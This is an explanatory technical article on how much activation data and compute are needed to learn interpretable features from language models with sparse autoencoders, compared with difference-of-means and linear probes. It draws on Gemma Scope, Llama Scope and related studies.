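# How much activation data is needed to learn interpretable features from a language model

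## What is learned from activations, and what counts as a sample

Interpretability research examines a neural network's internal states to work out what it computes. Much of this work on language models involves running a model on a large amount of text and saving the vectors it computes, called activations. Researchers then use the activations to learn a set of directions that match features, which are properties a person can recognise, such as French text, a closing quotation mark or a legal citation. Collecting activations requires running the model, so anyone planning such a study has to decide how many to collect.

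There is no agreed number of activations for learning interpretable features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used 210,000 from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 5 million per model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used 4 to 16 billion for each dictionary of directions it released for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used 40 billion for a single GPT-4 dictionary, about 190,000 times as many as Mendoza-Smith used.

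Dictionary size explains only part of the spread. The GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million entries and Mendoza-Smith's main one has 4,096, but *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a dictionary of 32,768 entries trained on 400,000 activations, while Gemma Scope dictionaries half that size were trained on 4 billion, ten thousand times as many. Many researchers seem to have chosen their amount of data by custom. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that little work had tested whether the usual scale is necessary. The studies also use their dictionaries for different purposes and count their data in different ways.

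### From text to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector entering a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

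The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP step then works on each token's vector separately. The vector holds 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Most of the studies here take it from the residual stream, though some use the output of the attention or MLP step. Each activation is one training example, so a passage of 128 tokens yields 128 examples from a single run of the model. Mendoza-Smith used passages of that length, so his 210,000 activations came from only about 1,640 passages.

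### Why there may be more features than dimensions

A single number in the activation vector usually doesn't stand for one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions not quite at right angles.

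In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept all five when they were rarely active, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

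This crowding makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and −0.81 along the other two. A threshold just above 0.31 removes every false reading. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at that strength, the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 while the active ones read 0.19 each, so no threshold can separate active features from inactive ones. If features are active independently, two or more coincide in 81 percent of cases when each is active half the time, but in only about 0.1 percent when each is active 1 percent of the time.

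Real models have far more room than this. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, against 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, so a great many nearly perpendicular directions fit. It is still a hypothesis that large language models store features this way, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results generalise. If large models do use superposition, learning their features may take a lot of data, because superposition works only when features are rare. A million activations would contain about one example of a feature that is active on one token in a million.

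### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that tries to undo superposition without any labels. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x of length d and computes D numbers:

f = σ(Ex + b).

Here E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the few numbers that survive:

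x̂ = Wf + c.

The D columns of W are the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few of them plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts E, b, W and c to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S for using too many directions, with λ setting the balance between the two. The width D normally exceeds d, sometimes by a lot: Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations of length 512.

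Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. Earlier papers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to overlook that a latent may not match any feature.

The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs, which both Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the rest (the L1 penalty).
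- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keep only the k largest values for each activation and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so that k holds on average and a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold, set anything below it to zero, and penalise the number of latents that remain active (the L0 penalty).

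Gemma Scope and its successor for the Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), mainly use JumpReLU SAEs. The type of SAE matters when comparing data budgets, because an SAE that may use more latents per token can reconstruct activations more easily. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) compares three variants trained with the same width and the same amount of data. The JumpReLU SAE accounted for 76 percent of the variation in held-out activations and the two TopK variants for 68 percent, but the JumpReLU SAE used about 100 latents per token and the others used 32.

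### Enough data for what?

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest number of examples needed to meet a stated goal with a stated probability. Interpreting that number requires knowing both the goal and the probability.

A minimal requirement is that the collection contain at least one occurrence of a given feature. If the feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent draws, then the probability that U activations include no occurrence is (1 − p)^U, as Koriagin and colleagues note. For a feature active on one token in a million, a 95 percent chance of at least one occurrence takes about 3 million activations. Mendoza-Smith's training set of 200,000 would miss such a feature 82 percent of the time, and a set of 5 million would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. This frequency is at the low end of the range that Bricken and colleagues report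 for their latents, which typically activate on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. One occurrence is hardly enough to learn a feature's direction, so 3 million is a lower bound.

Studies of SAEs pursue three more ambitious goals than this, and each needs its own budget.

Researchers usually measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations by explained variance. This is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error on held-out activations to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is easy to compute and close to what the training loss rewards, but it is a poor measure of how much the SAE helps us understand the model. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible one,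 but it would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

**Finding a chosen concept.** The researcher names the concept in advance and has labelled examples of it. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification tasks, on subjects like sentiment and the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. A dictionary succeeds on a task if one latent predicts the label well, regardless of its other latents.

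**Recovering a reproducible dictionary.** Cunningham and colleagues state the aim formally. If each activation is a sparse sum of unknown true directions, the SAE should contain a latent that nearly equals each of those directions. In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so researchers use a weaker check, training a second SAE and counting how many latents reappear, one to one. Widespread disagreement means that at least one SAE has failed, since two SAEs that had both found the true directions would agree. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because two runs can share the same bias.

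Training an SAE to reconstruct activations well can take less data than training one to produce a publishable list of the model's features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of latents had a close one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million, the share was 29 percent.

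More data does not fix every failure to reproduce latents. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 explained 99.6 percent of the variance, yet of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, about 47 had no counterpart in a second run from a different random start. The cause was a single direction that carries nearly all the variance in GPT-2's activations. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction equally well from many different sets of latents. When they added an L1 penalty and kept the other training settings the same, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6 to 95 percent.

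### Unique activations and presentations

A budget of "5 million tokens" can mean either the number of unique activations collected or the number of presentations, which counts each time an activation is shown to the optimiser, including repeats. Koriagin and colleagues call the first U and the second N, so N divided by U is the number of passes over the data. The unique activations determine which features are present in the data. Repeating them gives the optimiser more chances to fit those features but cannot add missing ones.

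| Study | Width | Unique activations (U) | Presentations (N) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendoza-Smith, main setting | 4,096 | 200,000 | 1.28 million | 6.4 |
| Delisle and Tan | 4 × activation length | 5 million | 82 million | 16 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, smallest budget | about 16,000 or 65,000 | 5 million | 5 million | 1 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 |

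Two of these studies each used 5 million unique activations, but Delisle and Tan's SAEs received sixteen times as much training on them as Ghosh and colleagues' did. Delisle and Tan took their activations from 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ghosh and colleagues kept one activation in a hundred from 500 million tokens of web text, so their activations come from a hundred times as much text.

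### Why tokens from one document are not independent samples

That spread matters because neighbouring activations resemble each other. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each new vector, and documents tend to stay on one subject. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap by approximating each activation as a combination of earlier activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, this explained up to 80 percent of the activation's variance. That figure somewhat overstates the resemblance, because 500 directions will capture part of any vector. But the activations were also much more structured over time than an artificial signal built for comparison.

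*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along an individual feature's direction also lingers after the token that activated the feature. The signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control that keeps individual sentences intact, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole.

The SAE loss adds up the error one token at a time. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the features on one token are independent of those on the next. Training still runs well under that assumption, but because features are related across tokens, the number of activations overstates how much information they give the SAE.

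The standard correction for clustered samples in survey statistics treats n examples in clusters of m, with correlation ρ within each cluster, as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examples for estimating an average. With passages of 128 tokens and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, Mendoza-Smith's 210,000 activations would be worth about 15,000 independent ones. The real correlation must differ from feature to feature. A feature for commas turns on and off within a sentence, so its correlation is low. A feature for writing about chess is likely to be active through most of a chess article and absent elsewhere, so the number of documents is closer to its true sample size. This clustering is also why Koriagin and colleagues decline to treat the (1 − p)^U formula as a guarantee.

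Collection procedures can reduce the problem. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them all together, so that each training batch drew on many different texts. They report from practical experience, not a controlled experiment, that taking too many tokens per passage and making repeated passes over the same data seemed to leave more latents permanently inactive. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in blocks of about a million activations and guessed, without testing it, that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference. Shuffling changes which activations arrive together but doesn't increase the number of passages they come from.

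## What each activation costs to compute, store and train on

Researchers have to run a forward pass of the language model on each passage they draw activations from, then train the dictionary on those activations. Keeping the activations for later also takes disk space. The forward pass accounts for most of the computing when researchers train one small dictionary on a large model, but only a percent or two when they train hundreds of dictionaries on the same text.

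### Operations per activation

Each weight in the language model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass requires about 2 operations per parameter per token. The pass can stop at the layer where the researcher wants activations. If P is the number of parameters up to and including that layer, computing one activation takes about 2P operations.

An SAE of width D, trained on activations of length d, has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix with dD entries each. Training it takes more computation than running it, because the optimiser also needs gradients. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists six main computations in a training step: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and a bias subtracted from the input.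 Without shortcuts, each takes about 2dD operations per activation, for a total of about 12dD. This agrees with a common rule for neural networks, 6 operations per parameter per training example, because the two matrices have 2dD parameters.

The two costs are equal when 2P = 12dD, which gives a break-even width of

D = P / (6d).

For a narrower SAE, most of the computing goes into producing activations. For a wider one, most of it goes into training.

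Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a good worked example because Koriagin and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on its layer 15. Its activations have 4,096 entries. Each layer has about 42 million parameters in its attention step and 176 million in its MLP step. Counting from layer 0, a pass through layer 15 uses 16 layers and about 3.5 billion parameters, so an activation costs about 7 billion operations. (The model also has a large table that turns tokens into vectors, but looking up a row needs no multiplication.)

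| SAE width | Forward pass, billions of operations | SAE training, billions of operations | Training's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k (16,384) | 7.0 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 32k (32,768) | 7.0 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 64k (65,536) | 7.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 128k (131,072) | 7.0 | 6.4 | 48% |
| 1M (1,048,576) | 7.0 | 51.5 | 88% |

The break-even width is about 142,000 latents, slightly above the widest SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained. It rises by about 8,900 latents with each further layer of Llama, from about 53,000 at layer 5 to about 231,000 at layer 25.

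Small models have much lower break-even widths. Mudide and colleagues worked with layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where an activation has 768 entries and takes roughly 0.11 billion operations to compute. Training their standard SAE, with 24,576 latents, takes about 0.23 billion operations per activation, so they used about twice as much compute on the SAE as on the language model. With an SAE of the same width, Llama's forward pass would still take almost six times as much compute as the training.

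### What the formulas leave out

The 2P figure leaves out the compute for comparing each token with earlier tokens, which involves no stored weights. For Llama, this adds about 2 percent with passages of 1,024 tokens and about 15 percent with passages of 8,192. At 131,072 tokens, it would take more than twice as much compute as the rest of the forward pass, so the formula is reliable only for the short passages that SAE researchers usually collect.

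The figure of 12dD can be several times too high. In a TopK SAE only k latents are active on a token, and Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, code that skips the inactive ones. The encoder still has to compute every latent to find the largest, and Mudide and colleagues report that this step then limits training speed. If the other five computations take almost no compute, training compute falls from 12dD to about 2dD and the break-even width rises sixfold, to about 850,000 latents for Llama at layer 15. Sparse kernels don't transfer automatically to JumpReLU SAEs, because the usual method of learning the thresholds also sends gradients to some inactive latents.

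Converting operation counts into running times requires an assumed chip speed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) equate 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations with about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, running at half its peak speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At this rate, producing 1.28 billion Llama activations, the largest set that Koriagin and colleagues collected, would take about five hours on one chip. Training on each activation once would take about half an hour for a 16k SAE and four and a half hours for a 128k SAE. These are only estimates, because Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

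It is fair to assume that training a wide SAE runs at half of the hardware's peak speed. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8 percent of peak with about 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, processing a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Their narrow SAEs were less efficient because moving activations onto the chips took longer than the training update.

### Storing activations or computing them again

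A Llama activation has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KiB at 2 bytes per number. Koriagin and colleagues' 1.28 billion activations would fill 9.54 TiB. A token's index in the vocabulary fits in 4 bytes, so an activation takes up about 2,000 times as much space as the token that produced it.

Storing activations at 4 bytes per number takes twice as much space as storing them at 2 bytes. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes, so 8 billion activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used 2 bytes for Llama-3.1 8B and cites Gemma Scope's finding that the two formats perform similarly, so there is little reason to use 4 bytes for a new collection.

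The alternative is streaming, which means generating activations during SAE training and discarding them after use. Ghosh and colleagues ran text through the model, held the activations in a temporary buffer, drew training batches from it and refilled it with activations from new text. Streaming needs almost no disk space, but training a second SAE later requires a second set of forward passes.

Discarding an activation doesn't save the computation that produced it. For Ghosh and colleagues' smallest budget, the model still processed 500 million tokens to supply 5 million training examples. Keeping only ten activations from each 1,000-token document gives less correlated samples, but it takes a hundred times as much computation per activation as keeping all 1,000, because the model still has to process the earlier tokens.

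Lieberum and colleagues chose to store their activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Storage also let them retrain SAEs and try new sparsity settings without running Gemma again. They would have preferred streaming if they had known every setting in advance, or had lacked disk space or fast enough disks.

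Their calculation may not carry over to a smaller group renting its equipment. At the H100 rate above, running Gemma 2 9B to its middle layer over 8 billion tokens takes about 40 hours on one chip, and storing the resulting activations takes 100 TiB. Whether storing them is cheaper than recomputing them depends on local prices and on how many times the group will reuse the data. It also depends on the number of layers, because storage grows with each layer kept, while a single pass can regenerate all of them.

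Disk speed also limits training. An SAE has only two layers, so it processes data quickly. The SAE that processes 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds needs about 91,000 activations per second, or about 1.2 GiB per second for Gemma 2 9B at 4 bytes per number. Ten SAEs reading separately would need ten times that. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to many training jobs. A job that fell behind could receive its missed batches later, so different SAEs did not always train on the same activations or in the same order. The researchers judged the gain in efficiency well worth this loss of control.

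For a run with U unique activations and N presentations, the total cost when activations are stored is

2PU + 12dDN.

Streaming without reuse makes U equal to N. Storing activations and replaying them can make U smaller, which reduces the first term but not the second. Koriagin and colleagues also account separately for generating activations and training on them.

### One pass for many dictionaries

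A forward pass produces an activation at every layer it reaches, and any number of SAEs can train on each one. Ameisen and colleagues note that collecting activations from all layers takes the same number of operations as collecting from one, though it multiplies the data sent over the network by the number of layers. Strictly, the operation counts match when the single layer is near the end of the model, since someone who needs only layer 15 of Llama can stop the forward pass halfway.

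When several SAEs share activations from one layer, the break-even width applies to their combined width, so training can take more compute than the forward pass even if each SAE is below that width. For a Llama activation from layer 15, training nearly nine 16k SAEs, each with a different sparsity, takes as much compute as producing the activation. A researcher can therefore test several sparsities with less compute than another forward pass would take, provided the activations are on disk or all the SAEs train at once.

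In Llama Scope, a much larger case, He and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries, covering 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths, 32k and 128k. If a single pass over the text supplied activations for all of them, it would take about 14 billion operations per token, since it has to run through the whole model. Training all 256 dictionaries without sparse kernels would take about 1,030 billion operations per token, more than 70 times as many. The 128 activations per token would take up 1 MiB at 2 bytes per number, so a billion tokens would need slightly more than a petabyte of disk space.

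This is the main reason the share of computing spent on forward passes varies so much. They take about 90 percent of the computing in a study of one narrow SAE on a large model. In a full suite of SAEs they take a very small share, and using a large number of tokens mainly adds to storage and SAE training.

### What Gemma Scope and its successor cost

The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsities. To train them, Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB of activations. About 17 PiB of this was for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 8 billion activations for each layer and location. The rest came from longer runs for the widest SAEs, from Gemma 2 27B and from spare data.

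Google DeepMind's technical paper puts the compute at over 20 percent of the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to run a larger model that generated Gemma's training targets. The two percentages describe about the same amount. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and about 4.3 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens). Both comparisons then give about 6.4 × 10²² operations, or some 35,000 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed.

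Forward passes can account for very little of that compute. Running the 2B, 9B and 27B models once over all the required text takes roughly 10²¹ operations, less than 2 percent of the total. Even if the team generated the activations several times, training thousands of SAEs used the great majority of the compute.

In Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. That is about five times the storage used for the first Gemma Scope, which was 20 PiB, or about 22.5 petabytes. The new suite covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, whereas the first had SAEs for only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model.

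### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that cover several layers at once, which researchers use to trace how a model's computation develops across layers. One type is based on the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. In this type, called a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

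The extra parameters are in the decoder. In a model with 26 layers, a latent at the first layer has 26 decoder directions, one for each output it helps to predict, and a latent at the last layer has one. The average is about half the number of layers. If the number of latents per layer stays fixed, doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of latents and the average number of directions per latent, so the number of decoder parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

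Ameisen and colleagues published two estimates for Gemma 2:

| Model | Latents in total | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

These figures follow from the same rule of 6 operations per parameter. With L layers, each latent has one encoder direction and about L/2 decoder directions, so training takes about 6dD(1 + L/2) operations per token, where D is the total number of latents. For the smaller model, with d = 2,304, L = 26 and D = 2 million, this gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, would need about a seventh as much compute, or about 30 hours. The forward passes take about 1 percent of the published estimate for either model.

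A cross-layer transcoder can still be worth the compute. Ameisen and colleagues found that it needs far fewer latents in total than separate transcoders to reach the same performance. With equal training compute, it matched them on some measures and did better on others. They did not use sparse kernels, which could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to L/2.

McDougall and colleagues used a variant of those kernels, which made the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters grew with the square of the number of layers, so they had to split the decoder across many chips. They shortened training by starting from already trained single-layer dictionaries, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For all five sizes, they trained crosscoders on four layers of each model. Crosscoders are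 SAEs that reconstruct the activations of several layers together.

### Making the SAE cheaper to train

Two lines of work reduce the cost of SAE training without changing how many activations the language model must produce.

Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE divides the latents among several smaller SAEs, called experts. A small routing network sends each activation to one expert, and only that expert processes it. With E experts, training takes about 12dD/E operations per activation, plus a negligible number for routing. On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of standard TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

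The SAEs split into experts did worse than TopK SAEs of the same width. Different experts sometimes need the same feature, so each has to learn its own copy. Between 5 and 10 percent of their latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in the TopK SAEs. The drop in performance was small for the residual stream but could be large elsewhere. For the MLP output at layer 2 of GPT-2, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction preserved 70 percent of the model's performance, down from 89 percent with the TopK SAE.

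Switch SAEs may need more activations than other SAEs. Each expert trains on only its own share of the data, so when several experts learn the same feature, its examples are split among their latents. Mudide and colleagues trained every SAE on about 820 million tokens, so they did not test this.

Using experts saves a larger share of compute when the SAE is wider. For a 128k SAE on layer 15 of Llama, 16 experts would cut training from 6.4 to 0.4 billion operations per activation. The total, including Llama's forward pass, would fall by about 45 percent, compared with only about 10 percent for a 16k SAE.

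The other approach is to store and multiply numbers at lower precision. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 post by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven precision settings on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Memory is the main obstacle to training a wide SAE. An SAE with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B has 4.8 billion parameters. At full precision, the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 72 GiB in total. That nearly fills an H100, leaving little room for the language model and intermediate results.

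Using 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB for SAEs with 262,144 latents and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Scores on 113 classification tasks barely changed. But the low-precision SAEs were 23 times worse at reconstructing the first token of a sequence, which has unusually large activations and was excluded from the training data. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random to preserve small updates on average, reduced the gap to about a factor of two and slowed each step by less than 2 percent.

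By also recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, chanind-goodfire fitted training for an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one H100, while Gemma-2-2B streamed activations from the same chip. The test ran for only 200 steps, enough to show that training fits in memory but not that the SAE is good. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. Forward passes would take only about 2 percent of that time, so reducing the SAE's arithmetic can save a lot of time at this width. It does little for a single 16k SAE on Llama, where forward passes account for nine-tenths of the computing and the main ways to save are to collect fewer activations or stop at an earlier layer.

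## Choosing a method by the data it needs

The choice of method can change the number of activations a study needs by a factor of thousands. A researcher who can name a concept in advance can often learn a direction for it from a few hundred short texts. SAEs usually need millions or billions of activations, but the researcher doesn't have to name any concepts first.

Much of this difference comes from rare features. An SAE is trained on ordinary text, so if a feature is active on one token in a million, it takes about 72 million tokens to get 72 occurrences. A researcher who already knows the concept can search for 72 passages that contain it, or have a language model write them, and run only those through the model under study.

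The table covers the main options. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few inputs, in this case SAE latents. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models trained to describe activations in words.

| Method | Labels | Text to run through the model | Work for one more concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | For every concept | Tens to hundreds of short texts per concept | New labels and forward passes |
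| Linear probe | For every concept | Tens to about a thousand texts per concept | New labels and forward passes |
| Sparse probe on SAE latents | For every concept | The same, plus the SAE's own training data | New labels and forward passes |
| SAE | None for training | Usually millions to billions of tokens, once | Find a latent and test it |
| Activation oracle | For some of its training tasks | A mixture of tasks, once | Ask a question and check the answer |
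| Natural language autoencoder | Model-written summaries at the start | General text, once | Read the descriptions and check them |

### The error in a difference of means

The simplest supervised method takes the difference between the average activation on texts that contain the concept and the average on texts that don't. A short calculation gives the number of examples it needs.

Let δ be the true difference between the two class means, and let S = ‖δ‖² be the squared gap. Let T be the total within-class variance, which is the average squared distance of an activation from the mean of its own class. The average of n independent examples has an expected squared error of T/n. With n examples in each class, the estimated difference is therefore

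v = δ + e, where the expected value of ‖e‖² is 2T/n.

If the error e has components in many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to δ. Then v·δ is about S and ‖v‖² is about S + 2T/n, so the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

cos² = (v·δ)² / (‖v‖²‖δ‖²) ≈ S / (S + 2T/n).

Suppose the squared gap S is a tenth of the within-class variance T. With 20 examples per class, 2T/n equals S and the squared cosine is 0.5. With 200 per class, it is about 0.91. Reaching 0.99 takes nearly 2,000 per class, because cutting the remaining error to about a tenth takes about ten times as much data. The number of activation dimensions, d, matters only through T, which is the variance summed over all dimensions.

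A rough direction can still be a good detector. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If the variation in this example follows a bell curve and has equal variance in 50 directions, going from 20 to 200 examples per class raises the AUC only from about 0.87 to 0.93. The true direction would reach 0.94. Twenty examples per class may therefore be enough to build a detector, but not to compare the direction with others or use it to change the model's behaviour.

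The same formula also covers imbalanced and noisy labels. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the error term becomes T/n₊ + T/n₋, and most of it comes from the smaller class. A set of 1,000 texts with 50 positives gives about the same accuracy as a balanced set of 190. If a fraction f of the labels in each class is wrong, the gap between the averages is multiplied by 1 − 2f, and S by (1 − 2f)². With 20 percent of labels wrong, S falls to 36 percent of its value, and the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

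Here n is the number of independent texts, not tokens. Averaging over every token in a text can weaken the concept's signal. If only a tenth of the tokens in positive texts express the concept, the gap becomes ten times smaller and S a hundred times smaller. Offsetting that loss would take a hundred times as many tokens, even if the tokens were independent.

### Why a probe can need fewer examples than dimensions

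A linear probe is usually a logistic regression that predicts the probability that a concept is present, using a learned weight for each entry of the activation plus an offset. In Gemma-2-9B, an activation has 3,584 entries. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels, so a probe trained on 1,000 examples from this model can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random. High training accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe has learned the concept, and the probe needs some restriction to generalise.

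The most common restriction is L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For linear regression with this penalty, the effective number of parameters is

Σᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ),

where sᵢ measures how much the training activations vary along their i-th principal direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. A direction along which they vary a lot counts as nearly one parameter, and one along which they hardly vary counts as nearly zero. The data requirement then follows this sum, which can be much smaller than d. Logistic regression behaves similarly. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, its weights become proportional to the difference of the class means, so the two methods are closer relatives than they look.

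Sparsity also restricts the probe. If only k of D inputs matter, the number of examples needed typically grows like k log(D/k) instead of D. To see why it depends so weakly on D, consider choosing one latent from an SAE with 16,384. Suppose every latent were a coin flip unrelated to the concept. With 10 labelled texts, about 16 latents would match all the labels by luck. With 20 texts, the expected number is 0.016. Real latents are mostly inactive and labels are imperfect, so more than 20 texts would be needed, but doubling the SAE's width would still add only about one.

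This approach needs fewer labelled texts only if a few latents can describe the concept and someone has already trained the SAE. The data requirement then shifts to the unlabelled texts used to train the SAE.

### When one dictionary replaces many probes

An SAE needs more data than a probe, but the extra data can be worthwhile if researchers use the SAE for many concepts. Suppose a probe needs 1,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens per concept. Filling a 20-million-token buffer to train an SAE then takes as many forward passes as collecting activations for probes for 200 concepts.

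The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Twenty million tokens is a small amount of training data for an SAE, since Ghosh and colleagues could match few latents to their reference SAE even with 50 million. The narrower Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion activations, which would put break-even at 40,000 concepts, more than twice the 16,384 latents in each dictionary. Probes can also share text, since one passage can be labeled for several concepts and many probes can use the same negative examples.

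When a method needs little data, the forward passes take little time. On the H100 estimate used earlier, computing 20 million Llama activations at layer 15 takes less than five minutes, and 100,000 takes about a second and a half. Labelling can take far longer. If a person spends 30 seconds on each text, labelling 1,000 texts takes more than eight hours, and doing this for 200 concepts takes nearly 1,700 hours. A language model can label the texts much more cheaply, but the probe may learn the model's mistakes.

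Using an SAE to study a particular concept also requires labels. The SAE's thousands of latents are unnamed, so the researcher has to find one that matches the concept and check it on examples where the concept is present and absent. The fair comparison is between the labels needed to train a probe and those needed to choose and validate a latent.

### SAE probes with scarce, imbalanced and noisy labels

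If latents match concepts people care about, a probe built on them should need fewer labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. They used the last-token activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

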